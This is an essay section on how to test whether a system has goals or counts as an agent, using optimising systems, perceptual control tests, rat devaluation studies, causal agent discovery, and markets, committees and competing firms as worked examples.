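Doing well at a difficult task doesn't prove that someone represents the outcome. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, describe a computer model by the psychologist Richard Marken that catches a high baseball without predicting its path, although a fielder who makes such a catch seems to work out where the ball will land. The simulated fielder moves to keep the ball's sideways position in its view, and the speed at which the ball's image moves, at target values. This is enough to make the catch, though real fielders may do more.

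### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting arrangements, called its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target arrangements. The system must also keep moving towards the same target set despite disturbances along the way.

One example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, *x*, and repeatedly changes it to reduce (*x*² − 2)²:

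*new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)*

If the guess *x* is 1, the next guess is 1.004, and later guesses climb towards 1.414. If we overwrite the guess with 3, the next guess is 2.916, and later guesses fall back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if we overwrote a number they were using. This program recovers only from some changes, though. If we overwrite the guess with −1, it settles on −1.414, and if we overwrite it with 30, the guesses get further and further from any answer. Flint notes that every basin has an edge, beyond which the system no longer heads for its old target.

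Many systems don't qualify. If we move one billiard ball while several are rolling around a table, they will probably all stop in different places than they otherwise would have. If we push a satellite off course, it stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back any that escapes, so its target set is no smaller than its basin.

Flint studies a system as a whole, without first dividing it into an agent and its environment. The workers, materials and plans on a building site together form an optimising system, because the workers will rebuild a wall if someone removes it overnight. Leaving out part of the site would be like studying a gas without Maxwell's demon, which sorts its molecules. Flint's approach also covers systems in which no separate part does the optimising. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size, but we can't divide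 it into a part that grows and a part that makes it grow. Flint compares trying to do so to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

Optimising systems differ in three ways. Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can withstand. Duality is how clearly we can separate what does the optimising from what it acts on. Retargetability is whether a tiny physical change would make the system pursue a different target just as reliably.

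Suppose we put a robot in a valley and program it to make sure a ball reaches the bottom. If we build a barrier across the slope, gravity alone won't get the ball past it, but the robot can lift the ball over. The robot makes the system more robust to barriers but also adds new weaknesses, since a small error in the robot's memory could disable it. A different small change could make the robot carry the ball to the top instead, whereas no such change to a valley would make balls roll uphill. Flint suggests that this kind of retargetability may be close to what we mean by an agent. But it can't be enough, because anyone can retarget a thermostat by turning its dial.

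One objection is that the definition includes too much. *Defining optimization* points out that most definitions of optimisation include any system that settles into a stable state, although people are usually interested in it because it is surprising or impressive. Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, but a weak one. Calling something an optimising system therefore tells us little until we know which disturbances it can overcome.

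Flint has also warned against relying too much on the agent model, in which an agent receives observations from its environment and sends back actions but is otherwise separate from it. He thinks the model is useful, but that people who use no other model can't easily tell features of the world from features of the model. For example, it leaves out the physical workings of sensors and computers, so someone who always uses it may overlook the ways they can fail. He recommends switching between models. He also worries that people who think of themselves as agents of this kind, though the description fits humans only roughly, will build AI systems that it fits accurately.

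### Disturbing a system to find its target

We can look for a system's target by disturbing a variable and seeing whether the system cancels the disturbance. The control engineer William Powers used this idea to study human behaviour. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he criticised psychologists for dismissing control theory as a mere analogy with machines and for failing to describe control from the behaving system's point of view.

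His test begins with a guess about which variable the system controls. The experimenter works out how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it, applies the disturbance and measures what happens. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it hardly moves, and the system's actions account for the difference, the system is probably controlling it.

As Mansell and Carey describe, Powers asked people to use a joystick to control a cursor on a screen, for example by keeping it in one place, while a computer pushed it around at random. Suppose the cursor's position is the sum of the joystick's effect and the computer's push, and the person moves the joystick against any error in proportion to its size. The number that relates the movement to the error is the gain. Once the joystick has settled, the remaining error is:

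*error = push / (1 + gain)*

If the computer pushes the cursor 10 centimetres to the right and the gain is 9, the cursor ends up only 1 centimetre off, because the joystick has moved it 9 centimetres to the left. With a gain of 99, the error is 1 millimetre. Powers found that people's joystick movements closely matched the computer's pushes, but in the opposite direction. The movements were usually only weakly correlated with the cursor's position, even though participants were watching the cursor. Presumably the errors were so small that delays and unsteady hands obscured the relationship. A researcher who looked only for a link between what people saw and what they did could have missed how orderly their behaviour was.

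The test is valuable because people are bad at identifying targets just by watching. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a 32-second video of two pens pulling on opposite ends of a pair of knotted rubber bands. The person on the right moved one pen around a whiteboard. The person on the left was told to use the other pen to keep the knot over a dot. This meant moving in the opposite direction, and their pen left a pattern that looked a bit like two kangaroos boxing.

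In the first study, none of the 102 viewers worked out what the person on the left was trying to do. Many thought the person was drawing something or copying the other person's movements. In an online study, 26 of the 203 people who hadn't seen the demonstration before got it right. Telling people to watch the knot didn't help much in a third study, where 5 of 40 got it right, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the pen.

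Willett and colleagues also built a model whose only target was the position of the knot. Its pen movements correlated at 0.98 with the real ones. The model fitted best when its target was slightly away from the dot, probably because the person saw the board at an angle and kept the knot where it looked right. A system can only hold a target as it senses it, just as a thermostat holds the temperature at its sensor and not in the whole room.

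But the close fit doesn't show that the knot was the target, because a model that mirrored the other pen would have made almost the same movements. We know the target because we know the instructions. Without them, we could find out by replacing the left-hand band with one twice as stiff. A person keeping the knot still would then move only half as far as the other pen, while someone mirroring the pen would still move the full distance.

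A bowl also opposes a push on the ball inside it, so we should check whether the opposition depends on sensing. A participant who can't see the cursor can no longer cancel the computer's pushes, but a bowl opposes the push without sensing the ball. Mansell and Carey go much further, arguing that psychology should treat behaviour in general as the control of perceptions. That theory has attracted significant objections, but we can use the test without accepting it.

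### Making the outcome less valuable

Someone might keep pursuing a target out of habit, without considering whether the outcome is still worth having. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested rats for this with a procedure called outcome devaluation.

Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then let each rat eat one of the two kinds and injected it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that it became averse to that kind. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced food.

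Rats pressed the lever less if they had developed an aversion to the pellets they had earned by pressing it than if they had developed an aversion to the pellets they had received free. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone didn't explain the difference. No pellets arrived during the final test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The best explanation is that they had already learned that pressing produced a certain food, and pressed less because they no longer wanted it.

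Adams later found that more training could remove this effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the experimenters devalued the food, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. With the extra training, a goal-directed action seemed to have become a habit.

Nobody watching the rats press for food they liked could have reliably told whether they were pressing to get it or out of habit. A probability score for agency based only on that behaviour could also be the same in both cases. But the difference matters to someone who wants the rat to stop. Devaluing the food will discourage a rat that is pressing to get it, but stopping a habit may require removing the lever. Organisations can have similar habits. If staff still write a monthly report for a committee that no longer exists, deleting the task from their calendar may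 work better than explaining that the report is useless.

### Changing what an action does

We can change which actions lead to an outcome instead of changing how valuable the outcome is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

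Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

*pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7*

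If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. The table shows what happens if we change the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of going the chosen way (*p*) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
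| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |

In any one run, the variables are the mouse's choice, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism variable" for each, describing how it is determined. For the mouse's position, the mechanism is the slipperiness of the ice, *p*. For getting the cheese, it is the cheese's usual location, *q*. For the choice, it is the mouse's decision rule. The experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, gives the mouse enough runs to learn about the change, and sees whether its decision rule changes. If *q* changes from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left.

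The change has to be large enough to make a different action better. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.8, going right is still better, with a 0.65 chance of success, so even a perfectly rational mouse will keep going right. Someone who tried only small changes might wrongly conclude that the mouse wasn't an agent.

This method can also separate means from ends, which MacDermott et al.'s score can't always do. Suppose we arrange for the mouse to get cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. If it then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese.

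Kenton and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their test to the comparison between agents and devices. If a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour already has such a short description that a goal can't shorten it. The comparison is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may misclassify something that is useful by accident, like the rock in the pipe, as an agent.

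### Thermostats and their designers

An installed thermostat fails this test. Suppose someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature falls below 20°C, the thermostat still turns the heater on, which makes the room colder, so the heater stays on. But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat to turn it on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat by itself.

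They reach the same conclusion about programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a training process adjusts the program's policy so that it earns more reward. Suppose a program learns to steer a simulated car, the developers freeze its policy, and someone then swaps the left and right controls. The frozen policy will generally steer the wrong way. If the swap had come before training, the training process would have produced a different policy. The training process therefore counts as an agent, but the frozen policy usually doesn't.

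But a fixed policy can include instructions for adapting. A program might have learned to try each control briefly at the start of every drive and then steer according to what it finds. It would cope with the swap even though its policy never changed. Some language models also adapt during a single run without further training. Whether such a program passes the test depends on whether we define its policy as the way it steers on a particular drive or as the general rule that produces that steering.

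Critics of the paper have raised this problem in other forms. One asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of protecting its queen. Another objected that researchers often can't change a mechanism in the real world, and can only infer it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They also pointed out that people can change their decision rule in response to a single event, so we can't always treat the rule as fixed during an encounter.

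The results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. If a model of the mouse left out the cheese, the method would treat the mouse's position as its final goal. In one kind of reinforcement learning, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses these estimates to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of this system but only one in a simpler model. Their method also treats a person and a robot as a single agent if they share exactly the same goal. They prove that the method gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best possible decision, which no real system does.

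Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, replied to some of these objections. He argued that if we know the variables in a recurring situation, there is a natural way to separate them from the mechanisms behind them. He also said that humans would have evolved different reflexes in a different environment, so a reflex reflects an "agentic decision by evolution". On this view, reflexes and ants inherit agency from evolution, as thermostats inherit it from their designers. He contrasted them with "proper agents", such as humans, which can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but said his ideas about this distinction were only half developed. He thinks the definition is mainly valuable for clarifying what we mean by agency, even when nobody can carry out the experiment.

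Inherited agency depends on an object's history as well as what it can do now. Suppose a plumber chooses a rock to block a pipe, and an identical rock rolls into another pipe by accident. The plumber would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe, so the first rock inherits agency and the second doesn't. But if both pipes later widen, both rocks will let water through. Knowing about the plumber helps us explain why the first rock fits, but it helps us predict what will happen next only if the plumber is still around to replace the rock.

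### What each kind of adaptation tells us

A system with a fixed response will keep opposing the disturbances which that response suits. A thermostat will compensate for an open window, and a computer running TCP will slow down when it loses packets, but we have no reason to expect either to do something else if this doesn't work. We can usually predict such a system at least as well from its rule as from a goal. We can still reasonably say it has a target, as long as we don't infer that it has a plan.

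Learning supports the stronger prediction that the system will find a new way to reach an outcome if the old one stops working. How soon it does so depends on the kind of learning. A thermostat that learned by trial and error might discover that the modified heater cools the room, but only after running it several times. A person who reads a warning label on the heater can avoid turning it on. If a system changes its behaviour before it has experienced the new consequences, as the rats did when they pressed less for food they had come to dislike, that is evidence that it represents the outcome of its actions. If it changes only afterwards, it may simply be repeating whatever has worked. A system may also stop learning, so evidence that it adapted during training doesn't show that it still can.

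When people redesign a system, as Bitcoin Cash's developers did when they replaced its difficulty rule, the adaptation belongs to a larger system that includes them. To predict the next redesign, we need to know what the developers want, what they have noticed and whether they can agree. Selection can also adapt a population over generations without any of its members learning anything. Neither kind of adaptation is a reason to expect the individual system to adapt by itself. For example, a thermostat whose manufacturer has closed still works as intended, but its designers won't fix it when someone installs the wrong heater.

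## Whether a market has goals of its own

Markets seem more resourceful than a thermostat, which keeps signalling the boiler even after the fuel has run out. When a government stops prices from deciding who gets a scarce good, something else soon decides it, and people say the market found a way round the rules. If a market does this to achieve an aim, we should expect it to look for a way round the next rule too.

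### Price caps and trade bans

Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example of a small market with five buyers and five sellers. We can suppose that each buyer wants one unit of a good and each seller has one.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most that each buyer would pay | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Least that each seller would accept | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

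At a price between 5 and 6, three buyers and three sellers trade. The goods are worth a total of 24 to these buyers and cost these sellers a total of 9, so the total gain is 15, the most this market can produce.

Now suppose the government caps the price at 4. Only the two cheapest sellers will sell, but three buyers will want to buy. If the sellers serve whoever comes first, the buyers will arrive earlier and earlier. The good is worth only 6 to the third buyer, so he gives up when the time he would spend waiting is worth more than 2 to him. The other two then each spend 4 in money and time worth a little over 2, which is more in total than anyone paid before the cap.

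Sellers can also cut quality, since buyers with no alternative will accept a worse product at the same price. Or the seller who needs at least 5 can charge the third buyer an official 4 plus 1.50 in cash, which restores the third sale. Similarly, when a trade ban stops goods from crossing a border directly, they may travel through a third country, with a middleman taking a share.

A market like this has several features that we associate with agents. It persists while traders come and go. Its past affects its future through stocks, debts, contracts and expectations, and no single trader holds all of these. It responds differently to different interventions. For example, a cap lengthens queues, while a ban creates work for middlemen. It also recovers from disruption, as when a market hall floods and the traders start meeting in a car park.

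But a river has all four features too. It lasts for centuries although its water is always new. Past floods carved its bed, and the bed directs the water today. A dam makes the river rise, a ditch makes it turn, and if we fill in the ditch, it goes back to its old course. Hydrologists predict all of this from gravity and the shape of the land. We therefore need to ask whether we can predict a market better by assigning it a goal than by describing its traders.

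The traders' own aims explain everything that happens in the capped market. Buyers queue because they want the good, and the seller takes the cash because 5.50 is more than 5. No one has to be trying to get the goods to the people who value them most. We can also predict the waste from the traders' aims. The two remaining sales produce a gain of 14, but the buyers use up about 4 of it by waiting. An agent that wanted the largest possible gain would have no reason to make anyone queue.

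Treating the market as an opponent can still help a minister who is planning a price cap, because the minister will then ask what will replace the price. To predict whether that will be queues, shoddy goods or bribes, the minister needs to know how much the traders mind waiting, how easily they can lower quality, and how likely they are to get caught.

### Traders who bid at random

Markets can also move goods from the sellers with the lowest costs to the buyers who value them most, although nobody knows everyone's costs and values. This seems to require intelligence. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) tested how much of that intelligence has to come from the traders by replacing people with programs that bid at random.

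The idea came from a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University, as Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*. His students traded in a double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers asking prices at any time, and a trade happens when the two meet. Supply and demand crossed at a price between $82 and $86. None of the six buyers and six sellers knew this, but their prices quickly settled in the low eighties.

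The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to write one too. He and Gode wrote a one-line strategy. Each seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer bid a random amount between zero and what the good was worth to it. These traders had no memory and learned nothing. Their prices varied more than the students' did, but in both cases the market was about 99 per cent efficient, meaning that traders made about 99 per cent of the largest possible gain from trade. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this.

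This is partly because people who value a good more tend to bid more for it, even when they bid at random. In Tubaro's example, half of the first buyer's random bids would be above 5, compared with a sixth of the third buyer's and none of the last two buyers'. The highest bid has priority in the auction, so the buyers with the most to gain are likely to trade first.

A simpler case shows how much the rules contribute. Suppose there is one unit for sale. One buyer values it at 1, and a huge crowd of other buyers value it at β, which is less than 1. If we give the unit to a random buyer, it will almost certainly go to someone in the crowd. The efficiency is then β, which could be close to zero. If we sell it to the highest bidder instead, and everyone bids at random up to their own value, the highest bid from the crowd will be almost exactly β. The first buyer beats this with probability 1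 − β, so the expected efficiency is:

*(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²*

This is lowest when β is 1/2, at 75 per cent. If the crowd values the unit much less than the first buyer does, it rarely wins, and if it values the unit almost as much, little is lost when it does. Sunder reports the same minimum for this rule, and a minimum of 81 per cent if sellers can make offers too.

Gode and Sunder conclude that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that this credits the market with something the traders do. The random traders never accept a loss, and Gode and Sunder treat this as a budget limit that the market imposes. A market can stop a buyer with $50 from bidding $60, but it can't stop her from bidding $50 for something worth only $30 to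 her, because only she knows its value to her. Random traders without this limit produced an inefficient market, so the efficiency depends heavily on the traders' refusal to trade at a loss.

Gjerstad and Shachat also argue that the random traders' prices do not settle down. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people. For a simple program that learned from earlier bids and trades, it was 1.74, so traders seem to need to learn a little for prices to settle.

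The market's competence is divided between the traders, who know what the good is worth to them and refuse to lose money, and the rules, which match buyers with sellers. The market tends to reach an efficient outcome whatever order the bids arrive in, so it has a goal in the weak sense that a ball in a bowl has the goal of reaching the bottom. But no part of the market compares the current outcome with an efficient one.

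Experiments with language models show that changing either the rules or the traders can reduce the gains from trade. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, had four families of models trade under five sets of rules, with the same costs and values each time. When a central procedure collected and matched sealed bids and asks, the models achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gain on average. When buyers and sellers met in random pairs and each side could make one proposal, they achieved only 56.4 per cent. The best rules also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 per cent with central matching and 35.2 per cent in a double auction, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 63.8 per cent with central matching and 81.4 per cent in the double auction.

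Clever traders can do worse than random ones. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, ran double auctions with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Markets of GPT-5.4 traders averaged 36 to 67 per cent efficiency, depending on the round. The traders kept improving their offers one cent at a time, and the round often ended before they had agreed on a price. Markets of the smaller GPT-5.4 mini reached 91 per cent by the fifth round. Random traders may have done so well because they don't hold out for the last cent, but the experiments differed in other ways, and longer rounds might have helped GPT-5.4.

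If these markets had been aiming for efficiency, we would expect them to have compensated for stubborn traders. The causal definition of an agent also suggests looking for this, since it requires a system to adapt when its actions have different effects. The markets had no way to make the rounds longer or choose better rules, though the experimenters did.

### Peppers and mushrooms

An agent's choices should also be consistent. If someone with 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms is willing to swap a mushroom for a pepper, they shouldn't refuse the same swap another day if their holdings and tastes haven't changed. But a market can accept a swap one day and refuse it another, even when its total holdings and its traders' tastes are the same.

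Suppose that a market consists of Alice and Bob, who own 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms between them. Alice gives peppers twice as much weight as mushrooms, and Bob does the opposite:

*Alice's utility = 2 × ln(her peppers) + ln(her mushrooms)*

*Bob's utility = ln(his peppers) + 2 × ln(his mushrooms)*

The logarithms mean that an extra pepper matters less to someone who already has many. If Alice has *p* peppers and *m* mushrooms, her utility rises at a rate of 2/*p* per extra pepper and 1/*m* per extra mushroom. One more mushroom is therefore worth about *p*/(2*m*) peppers to her. To Bob, if he has the same amounts, it is worth about 2*p*/*m* peppers.

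An outsider offers the market one pepper for one mushroom. If Alice owns nearly everything, a mushroom is worth about half a pepper to her, so she accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, a mushroom is worth about two peppers to him, so he refuses. The market has 100 of each good in both cases but makes opposite choices, so no single preference over the totals can explain both.

We can also work out what happens when the division is less extreme. With these utilities, Alice always spends two thirds of her wealth on peppers and Bob spends one third of his. If Alice has a share *s* of the total wealth, the price at which the two of them stop trading with each other is:

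*price of a mushroom in peppers = (2 − s) / (1 + s)*

| Alice's share of the wealth | Price of a mushroom in peppers | Response to an offer of one pepper for one mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.58 | Accepts |
| 60 per cent | 0.88 | Accepts |
| 40 per cent | 1.14 | Refuses |
| 10 per cent | 1.73 | Refuses |

The division of wealth among traders records how past trades turned out. It is part of the memory that made the market look like an agent, but it also prevents us from attributing a stable preference to the market.

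Treating efficiency as the market's goal doesn't help predict which of the two choices it will make. Once Alice and Bob have finished trading, neither can gain without the other losing, so the outcome is efficient whichever of them is richer.

### The representative agent

Economists often treat all the consumers in an economy as one person, called the representative agent, whose choices match the total of everyone's choices. In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) argues that this is rarely justified, even if every consumer is perfectly rational.

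One condition that would justify treating the market as a single person is that everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending between goods in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. Alice and Bob don't meet this condition because their tastes differ. Another is that each person's share of total income stays fixed when prices change. If Alice's share were fixed at *s*, the market would behave like one person who gives peppers a weight of 1 + *s* and mushrooms a weight of 2 − *s*. If her share were different, these weights would be different too, so the market would behave like a different person.

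In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv likewise find that a representative agent with the same preference structure as the people it represents exists only under strong restrictions on their utility functions.

In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a more general result about excess demand, which is how much more of each good people want at given prices than they already have. Kirman explains that only three properties of excess demand are certain to carry over from individuals to the whole economy. It changes without jumps as prices change. Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price leaves it unchanged.

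For any pattern with these three properties, some economy of rational consumers produces it, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero. The economy as a whole can therefore choose one bundle of goods when it could have had another, and later do the reverse, which a rational consumer with fixed tastes would never do. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that this can happen even if everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income.

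A representative agent can match people's total choices exactly and still misrepresent what they want. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative agent prefers the first of two situations, but every person in the economy prefers the second. A government that treated the representative agent's preference as the economy's would choose the first and make everyone worse off.

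The representative agent can also stop matching the economy when we need to predict something new. Kirman cites a study of margin requirements, which limit how much people can borrow to buy shares. The rules affected some investors and not others, so the representative agent that matched the market beforehand no longer matched it afterwards. Similarly, someone who had learned to predict Alice and Bob's market by treating it as a single pepper-lover would be wrong about it after a tax moved most of Alice's wealth to Bob.

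Markets can still be predictable. In some models, demand becomes more regular when people's tastes or incomes differ widely, because their sudden changes of mind happen at different prices and largely cancel out. One of these results, by Jean-Michel Grandmont, assumes only that consumers stay within their budgets, not that they maximise anything. As with the random traders, a market's order need not come from anyone's aims.

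### Gains that a market leaves behind

A market's preferences might depend on who gets the goods as well as how many there are. A pepper for Alice and a pepper for Bob would then be different outcomes, and the market's two choices would no longer conflict.

Another problem is that a market can turn down offers that would together benefit everyone in it. Suppose an outsider makes two offers. Under the first, Alice gives up two peppers and Bob receives three mushrooms. Under the second, Alice receives three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms. Nobody can be forced to trade, so Alice blocks the first offer and Bob blocks the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained a pepper and Bob a mushroom. An agent that knew about both offers and could rank all the outcomes would have accepted both.

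Such a market is still hard to exploit. An outsider can't lead it through a series of trades that leaves it with less of everything, because anyone who would lose from a trade will refuse it. But avoiding such losses doesn't mean that the market takes every available gain.

One reply is that sensible people would find a way to take the gains. If peppers and mushrooms trade one for one, Alice could accept the second offer and give Bob 2.5 of her three peppers, which would more than make up for the two mushrooms he would lose. When side payments are impossible, an advance agreement may work instead. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two deals is offered. One gives Alice £500 and costs Bob £10, and the other does the reverse. If they agree before the toss to accept either deal, each gains £245 on average.

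Whoever loses the toss will be tempted to back out, so the parties need trust or an enforceable contract. They also need to agree on what is fair. They can't simply maximise the sum of their utilities, because the units of utility are arbitrary, and multiplying Alice's utilities by ten would give her ten times the weight.

Both sides are therefore right about some groups. Thousands of strangers on an exchange mostly can't arrange the side payments that two friends could easily agree on. To predict whether a group will take a gain that hurts some of its members, we should find out whether the members can talk, make binding agreements and settle on a fair division. Chupilkin's randomly paired traders missed over 40 per cent of the possible gain, although every trade they needed could have benefited both parties. A firm, by contrast, can order one department to accept a smaller budget so that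 another can earn more.

### Groups with a decision procedure

A firm also differs from a market because it can reach decisions as a body. The usual way of studying such decisions begins with a court. Three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract, which she did if the contract forbade a certain act and she did it anyway. They vote as follows:

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did she do it? | Did she break the contract? |
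|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but by majority vote the court holds that the contract forbade the act, that the defendant did it, and that she didn't break the contract. This kind of inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, distinguishes two ways for a group to decide. It can vote directly on the conclusion, in which case the defendant wins, or vote on the premises and accept what follows, in which case she loses.

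With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes three employees considering a pay sacrifice, which each will support only if it meets all of a set of criteria. Suppose there are three criteria and each employee thinks the proposal fails a different one. All three oppose the proposal, but if they vote on each criterion separately, each passes by two votes to one and the pay sacrifice goes ahead.

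List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain that the dilemma is one case of a general theorem they had proved in 2002. No method of combining judgments can always give consistent results while meeting three modest conditions: it must work for any consistent set of views that members might hold, give every member the same weight, and treat every question in the same way. A group that votes on the premises stays consistent by giving up the third condition, since it votes on some questions and derives the answers to others.

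Such a group can hold views that a majority of its members wouldn't vote for. Suppose a firm's policy is to open a branch in any city where demand is high enough and it can find suitable premises. In March, the board agrees that demand in Leeds is high enough. In June, it agrees that a building there is suitable. By September, most directors oppose the branch, some because they always doubted the demand and others because they never liked the building. If the board keeps to its recorded decisions, the branch will still open. Someone who treated the firm as holding beliefs and acting on them would predict this, but someone who asked each director about the branch would predict the opposite.

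This is a better case for an agent description than any we have found in markets, but a mechanical description does equally well, since we could also predict the opening from the votes on the two premises and the rule for combining them. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma and argues that the dilemma doesn't reveal a gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. On this view, it shows that we expect more consistency from individuals than majority voting can provide, which tells us about designing institutions and not about group minds.

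Describing the firm as an agent is more clearly useful when the firm also notices problems and changes its methods. If the landlord in Leeds pulls out, a firm with a settled plan to open there will look for another building, and we can predict this without knowing who will suggest it or how the board will vote. If the board could just as easily drop the plan, we again need to know about the directors to predict what the firm will do.

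### Agents made of other agents

A firm and its employees can both be usefully described as agents, even when they want different things. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, calls the larger system a superagent and its members subagents. He has no complete account of what distinguishes a superagent from a collection of agents that happen to be together. His practical test is whether the intentional stance is useful for the collective as well as for its members. A corporation often passes this test, but a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't.

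Kulveit thinks we lack good mathematics for such systems. Many existing theories start with agents but produce something else, such as a contract or the result of a vote. He wants a theory that represents superagents and subagents as the same kind of object, so that it can apply to teams, departments and whole companies. It should also describe conflicts between levels, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal, or a superagent becomes more agentic by making its members less agentic.

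A commenter on Kulveit's post suggests a simple model in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. In this model, a player has intent if some combination of goals and beliefs makes their choice the only best one. A player who tosses a coin can have intent, because they may believe that their opponent will correctly predict a choice of heads or tails but can't predict the toss.

This explanation no longer works if we treat both players as one agent, because there is no opponent left. Random behaviour can't normally be the only best choice for a single agent, so if both players toss coins, the pair has no collective intent, although each player may have intent individually. Combining two agents therefore needn't produce a third. The pair can have collective intent if both players make definite choices, but we can't use this to identify which real groups are agents, because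 some goal can be found for any deterministic behaviour.

### Harm without an agent behind it

Critch (2021) and Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described harmful processes that have no agent behind them. Their description is an alternative to attributing a goal to a group that keeps causing harm its members say they don't want.

Suppose 20 haulage firms compete for the same contracts. One cuts its drivers' rest breaks and lowers its prices, and the others lose customers until they do the same. The first firm then loses its advantage, but prices stay lower, all the drivers are more tired and there are more accidents. If one manager restores the breaks, her firm loses contracts to the other 19. If she resigns, her replacement faces the same choice.

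Competition may be a cause of the accidents, even though managers and drivers carry out every step. That doesn't make the industry an agent, because each firm's wish to keep its customers is enough to explain what happens. From outside, the industry seems determined to exhaust its drivers because the harm persists when people leave and returns after any single firm reforms.

The two descriptions lead to different remedies. If somebody were organising the cuts, we would need to find that person and expect them to try something else when we intervened. If competition is responsible, replacing managers will achieve little. A rest rule that inspectors enforce on all 20 firms could work, because a firm that obeyed it would no longer lose customers to rivals that didn't. Some firms might still falsify their records to save money. To prevent this, we would need to know what each firm would gain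 by cheating and how likely the inspectors are to catch it.

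## Reproduction, tested on languages

Competition can spread short rest breaks through an industry even though no manager wants them. Over many generations, a similar process can produce things that look designed but aren't, such as wings and eyes. People often say that languages, too, live, spread and die out. Languages do reproduce in a loose sense. Spanish and Italian resemble Latin because they derive from it, which is all our definition of reproduction requires. But this isn't enough to show that a language is an agent.

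### Design without foresight

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success. Suppose half the moths in a wood are dark and half are pale, and each moth has a single parent of the same colour. Birds spot the pale moths more easily, so a dark moth leaves 1.2 offspring on average and a pale one leaves 0.8. Dark moths go from 50 per cent of the population to 60 per cent in one generation and 98 per cent in ten. The proportions wouldn't change if all the moths were the same colour, if offspring didn't take after their parents, or if birds ate both kinds equally often.

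Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, describes the effect of selection with an equation by George Price:

*change in the average trait = covariance of relative fitness and the heritable trait*

Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average, and covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If we score dark moths as 1 and pale moths as 0, the covariance between score and relative fitness in the first generation is 0.1, which equals the rise in the share of dark moths from 50 to 60 per cent.

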